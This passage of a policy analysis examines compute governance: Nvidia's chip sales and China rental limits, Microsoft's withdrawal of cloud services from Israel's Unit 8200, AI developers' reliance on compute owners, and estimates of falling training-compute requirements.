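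Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "wilful blindness". Gregory Meeks, another member of the House, said that Huang now accepted that some chips had reached China, after earlier saying there was no evidence of smuggling. That account comes secondhand from a Ukrainian report, Novostimira's *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю*. Huang's claim about what Nvidia believed could be true even if many chips were diverted, because Nvidia often sold to companies that resold the chips.

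### Nvidia's limit on Chinese rentals

Shortly before the November rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had verbally told data-centre customers to direct at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers in future contracts. CNBC then reported that Nvidia would not currently sell to anyone renting more than half of its GPUs to Chinese companies. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* attributes this to two people familiar with private communications, and Nvidia did not respond to CNBC. Nvidia had also warned buyers in recent months about the Remote Access Security Act, which is still before the Senate. According to NDTV Profit, the warning was about legal action that both Nvidia and its customers could face.

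Reports differ on what the limit measures. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a share of revenue, while CNBC's sources described it as a share of chips. If Chinese customers pay higher prices than others, a provider that earns 55 per cent of its revenue from them might be renting them only 45 per cent of its chips.

A limit based on a share also does little to restrict the largest providers. A company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to a Chinese developer and stay within the limit, while one with 1,000 chips would break it by renting out 600. Nvidia's policy, as reported, therefore reduces its exposure to companies that exist mainly to serve China, but doesn't limit the size of the model that a Chinese company can train. The November rule's threshold is much stricter for large data centres.

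Sellers went further once the rule took effect. In late November, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a CNBC report that chip sellers were refusing to sell to any cloud company that rented capacity to Chinese firms, even though the rule permits such rentals below the threshold. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Many shipments to each of these countries now need licences, so Nvidia may have paused them simply to comply.

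A seller has a good reason to refuse more business than the law requires, because it cannot easily check whether a data centre rents 700 chips to Chinese companies or 800, but it can ask for a promise to rent them none. This hurts customers whose business is still lawful. These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources and cover only a few weeks, so the sellers may become less strict once they have learned how the government applies the rule.

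### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the Chinese cases, a government was trying to restrain foreign companies. Microsoft, however, withdrew services from part of a friendly state's armed forces without any government publicly ordering it to.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit intercepts communications for the Israeli military. The journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and the unit. Some of their sources said the recordings had helped the military prepare air strikes.

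Microsoft's executives knew the unit was a customer but disputed how much they knew about the data. The unit's commander had met Satya Nadella, the chief executive, in 2021, but the company said Nadella had not known what the unit planned to store. In May 2025 the company had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged then that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

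Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year before the August report, under the name No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). Some interrupted company events, and in August a group occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of the protesters. Their influence is hard to separate from the journalists'. The protests had not changed the company's position by May, but they made the subject difficult to drop.

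Microsoft ordered a new review after the article appeared. On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company had examined only its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and had not opened the customer's files. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

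The Microsoft case is evidence that an owner can act on metadata and its own correspondence. But Microsoft already had most of those records in May and needed the journalists to tell it what to look for. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. The Guardian also reported that executives worried about whether some staff in Israel had been fully open about the unit's work. A company may therefore fail to learn what its own employees know, as well as what its customers encrypt.

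The withdrawal came 50 days after the article. By then, The Guardian reported, the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If that is right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without doing much to stop it. The refusal was also narrow, because Microsoft kept other Israeli government contracts, including cybersecurity work. In 1941, Portal had similarly objected to one use of his aircraft while continuing to supply them for other uses.

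### What cooperation costs the owners

Owners have a serious objection to limits on Chinese customers, which is that they lose business. Megaspeed's records show how much money a single Chinese customer could bring, and other providers are already losing business. According to Leon, sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300 chips meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and the rental price of those chips fell by about 7 per cent in a month as Asian providers offered their servers to American customers. Udinmwen quotes a complaint that Nvidia's limit "will definitely hurt business".

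An owner loses less by refusing once its competitors must refuse too. This helps explain why the reported refusals became much stricter after the November rule, but it doesn't excuse an owner that ignores clear signs of smuggling.

Owners also risk losing customers who expect their files to stay private. Microsoft insisted that it had not opened the Israeli files, probably in part to reassure those customers. Its privacy commitments also made it slower to discover what the unit was doing.

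Unclear law gives owners another reason to wait. Nvidia says it follows the official lists of prohibited customers, and Megaspeed was not on them when it bought most of its chips. If Nvidia had refused to supply any foreign provider with large Chinese customers in 2024, it would have turned away business that the government's advice on cloud computing appeared to allow. But the lists are a weak defence for the period after June 2025, because by then Nvidia had decided it should not sell to Megaspeed.

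### Who should decide what an owner refuses

The same power that let Microsoft stop serving Israel's Unit 8200 would let it withdraw from an air-defence network or a public health agency. Voters did not elect Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and an Israeli court could not easily have made him explain his evidence. He said Microsoft had applied its rule against mass surveillance worldwide for more than two decades, but outsiders cannot check this because the company does not publish a list of the governments it has refused.

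The argument for letting companies refuse is that supplying a service makes them partly responsible for what customers do with it. A government that wants the work done can normally hire another provider or do it itself. Forcing Microsoft to continue would also have made its engineers support work the company had concluded was wrong. These are good reasons to allow refusal in a competitive market, but they weaken as the owner gets harder to replace. A refusal by Nvidia would do far more damage to most AI companies than a refusal by one cloud provider.

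Private refusal can also hide decisions that a government ought to make openly. Legal 500 warns companies that a supplier can cut them off without public notice, as Nvidia did in June 2025. A company on the Entity List can read the government's stated reason and petition for removal. While Megaspeed was only on Nvidia's list, it had no comparable public procedure, and other suppliers had no official warning about it.

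## How far AI development depends on compute owned by others

A developer that loses its cloud provider can look for another, move to its own data centre or make do with less compute. The harder these options are, the more an authority gains by controlling the owners of compute.

### Who owns the chips that developers use

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing top speeds, so the estimate reflects real performance only roughly. It also leaves out some smaller owners.

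The next table combines usage estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Range (millions) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
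| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI itself, now SpaceX |

Of the five developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had to rely on compute owned by outside companies. The other three mostly used their own chips or their parent company's.

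### When the owner is also the holder

If the US government wanted to stop a training run at Google DeepMind, it could not ask a third party to switch off the chips, because Google owns both the chips and the developer. Google would lose the model as well as the use of its data centre, so M in the earlier penalty formula would rise from the profit on one customer to the value of a leading AI product. The chance of discovery, q, would probably fall, since no other company would hold invoices and usage records that could contradict Google's. The government could still put pressure on the companies that supply the chips, but this would be easier with Meta, which relies mainly on Nvidia, than with Google. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, although it needs other companies to manufacture them.

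Owners that develop AI also compete with their customers. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own need for compute first, or learn about Anthropic's business by serving it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such an owner might be quick to refuse a rival. But all three have invested heavily in Anthropic and use its models, so they would lose money if it ran short of compute. An authority would have to consider both motives, whether or not one of them sent it a report.

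xAI changed roles within months. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's agreement for SpaceX's Colossus data centre covers more than 220,000 GPUs and costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the investment researchers PitchBook (2026). Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or between two and a half and four months' rent. That is expensive but bearable for a company of Anthropic's size, provided that somebody else has enough free chips.

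### Developers that want their own data centres

The CIA became less dependent on the Air Force by buying an airline, and Anthropic is partly reducing its dependence on compute owned by others in a similar way. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion project with the cloud company Fluidstack to build data centres to its own requirements in Texas and New York. It now has a larger programme, Anthropic Direct. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report based on the Financial Times, describes about a dozen sites under construction in North America that will house chips Anthropic controls. The sites are partly meant to cut costs. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of it on expensive rented capacity that the new sites should replace.

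Other companies will still own much of the infrastructure Anthropic uses. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Forlini puts Anthropic's rent over the five-year leases at $125.2 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the Australian firm Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own and pay for another group of sites. But Anthropic is buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom and helping to design the buildings, according to *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* in The Indian Express.

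An authority that wanted to restrain Anthropic would therefore have to deal with a landlord instead of a cloud provider. If the tenant controls the chips, the landlord doesn't have a cloud provider's usage records or software controls. It can read the electricity meter and, as a last resort, cut the power, which might shut down everything in the building.

Anthropic will keep relying on the large owners of compute for some time. The Indian Express counts $895.4 billion in commitments by Anthropic up to 2045, most of which it cannot cancel. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $396.7 billion of this, or 44 per cent. Fluidstack, Lambda and former cryptocurrency miners such as Hut 8 have also become suppliers, because they already had land and electricity. They give Anthropic more alternatives to any one owner. But most are American companies, so the US government could impose the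 same duties on them.

OpenAI seems to have moved in the other direction. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) describes its plan for a huge campus in Ohio as a turn from building compute to renting it. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026, and the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate the campus. Yet in November OpenAI referred to "the campuses we own and operate" (Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*), so it may own some campuses and rent others.

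The Ohio lease also gives Nvidia a reason to keep OpenAI in business. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI abandons the lease and the site has to be sold for less than its value. If Nvidia complied with a government request to stop supplying OpenAI, it would risk having to make that payment as well as losing sales.

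A developer can switch between compute owners more easily if its software runs on several kinds of chip. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips as a single pool, but took years to make this possible. An analyst quoted in the article thinks that only the biggest companies can afford to do this, and that switching is harder for training a model than for running a finished one. Switching is therefore easiest for the developers an authority is most likely to worry about.

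### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Barnett gives a range of estimates for how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate of about threefold a year.

A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put the models' abilities on one scale. They then assumed that

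C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The number k measures how much extra compute helps, while b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 in three families of Meta's Llama models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

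e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This result is very sensitive to k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. With the same rise in b, those two values would produce factors of about 12 and 4.4 respectively. Ho and colleagues also considered different rises in b, and their full range of factors runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimates are for *catch-up progress*, or how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, finds a median of 16× per year. The author expects about 20× in the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

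Part of the difference comes from what each method counts. A developer catching up can use *distillation*, or training on a stronger model's outputs, and the estimate normally leaves out the compute used for the stronger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they could identify them.

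The data are also thin, because companies often keep their training compute secret. An Epoch AI newsletter reviewing the estimates shows how a simple comparison between models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million in a year. Its author, who worked on the 2024 estimate, accepts that the estimate wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods, which might have made the result as much as nine times too high. He guesses that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

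The catch-up estimates are the least certain, but they seem more relevant to an authority that wants to keep new actors from gaining an existing ability, since nothing prevents an evader from using distillation.

Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, which the 40,000 H100s in the earlier example would perform in about 86 days. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches a tenth of its present level after

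t = ln 10 ÷ ln r years.

The last column of the table shows when 757 H100s, just under the November rule's threshold, could do the job in the same 86 days.

| Fall per year | Source of the figure | Years to one tenth | Years until 757 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Estimate from 2024 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI newsletter | 1.0 | 1.7 |
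| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | MIRI, title | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations would therefore cover this ability for between seven months and two years. The authority could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more customers doing harmless work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or start with a large share of all compute.

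The table may overstate how much small developers gain. The Epoch AI newsletter describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design for a very small training job and 26 times less for one 30 times larger. If improvements generally help large jobs most, a developer with 757 chips will benefit less than the overall estimates imply. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the job in the table, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

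### What openly released models change

An evader doesn't need to train a model if somebody publishes the weights of a good enough one. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The gap was about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

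The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag for cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers can tune their models for well-known tests, which may make an open model look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use.

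Suppose a cloud provider refuses to let a company train a model for writing malicious code. If an open model reaches the same ability seven months later, the company can download it, so the refusal has delayed the company by seven months. After that, no other provider can withhold the ability by refusing to host training either, because nobody needs to train another model to get it.

The authority still has some influence before an open model is published, because Z.ai and its competitors need a great deal of compute to train one. Restrictions on those developers might lengthen the lag, but improvements in training efficiency would shorten it. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of about 2.2 in four months, so a developer with less than half the leader's compute could match the leader's present model four months from now.

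### Training spread over many sites

Distance between sites slows training more when they exchange results more often. Suppose several sites are training a model with one terabyte of weights, and a line between them carries 100 gigabits a second. Sending the weights once takes 80 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, they spend 89 per cent of their time waiting. If they exchange weights only once every 500 steps, that share falls to less than 2 per cent.

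However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so combining them can waste some of the work. If little work is wasted in the largest training runs, a developer could use many modest data centres instead of one large enough to see on satellite images, which would make compute harder to control. In April 2026, MIRI examined whether covert training of this kind could undermine international restrictions on AI.

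Developers already have a commercial reason to use smaller sites. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic originally wanted larger data centres but will now consider ones of only 50 megawatts, because they are quicker to obtain. Even a site that size could power nearly 40,000 H100s before allowing for cooling, so it would not be hard to detect. Distributed training is more useful for splitting a job among providers to stay below their reporting thresholds than for hiding it.

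### Chinese chips and independent clouds

Chinese developers have some compute that no American cloud provider can switch off. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies mainly own Huawei's Ascend chips and the less powerful Nvidia and AMD models designed to comply with US export rules. Most of these chips are probably in China. The data exclude smuggled chips, so they understate how much compute Chinese companies have.

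Of the two, only Huawei's chips replace the American supplier. Chinese manufacturers have to produce them without ASML's most advanced machines, which Dutch export controls keep out of China. Some Chinese customers rented Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, even though renting abroad is less convenient and exposes a company to American rules, which suggests that domestic chips were not yet good or plentiful enough. Huawei also appears to offer little alternative to developers in other countries, since Epoch AI assigns the company's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. But the more the United States restricts rentals, the more Chinese companies will be willing to pay for domestic chips, even inferior ones. In the earlier model, K is rising while Huawei works to reduce s.

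Some governments want a *sovereign cloud*, meaning computing services that foreign companies and governments cannot cut off. A European cloud owned by a European company would protect its customers from a decision like Microsoft's to stop serving Unit 8200. If it ran on Nvidia chips, buying more would still be subject to American export rules. It would also need to be very large to replace the American providers for a leading developer, since even xAI, the smallest of the five in the first table, used the equivalent of 615,000 H100s.

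A sovereign cloud may reduce the US government's power over the cloud's customers and strengthen the sponsoring government's authority, because the cloud's owner would be within the sponsor's jurisdiction.

### Why the leading developers may stay dependent

The best evidence that the chokepoint will last is how much the leading developers are spending on compute, since they would hardly sign such large contracts if they could make do with less. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew even more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and wants to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' sources. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, called the search for computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

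Efficiency gains have not reduced demand for compute, because developers use the savings to build more capable models and serve more people. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for its roughly one billion users.

New algorithms may themselves depend on compute. Research at the University of Chicago, summarized in a piece published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and could not simply be scaled up from small experiments. This makes it less likely that a small group could overtake the leaders through cleverness alone, but it does little to stop the group from copying an advance once the leaders have published it.

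Sastry and colleagues expected the leading models to keep needing more compute while older abilities needed less, and these figures suggest how fast that gap grows. Suppose training a model to have some ability takes a leading developer's entire fleet of chips for a month. If the fleet grows 17-fold over two years and the compute needed falls sixfold each year, training for the same ability would then take about one six-hundredth of the fleet for a month. By then many other companies could do it on their own hardware.

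The leading developers also depend increasingly on how fast the world can make chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the total supply because most AI compute still goes elsewhere. They may take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could grow only about as fast as chip production. A delay at Nvidia or TSMC would then threaten a developer with its own data centers far more than a cloud provider could. OpenAI plans to use chips of its own design, which would make it less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still need another company to manufacture them.
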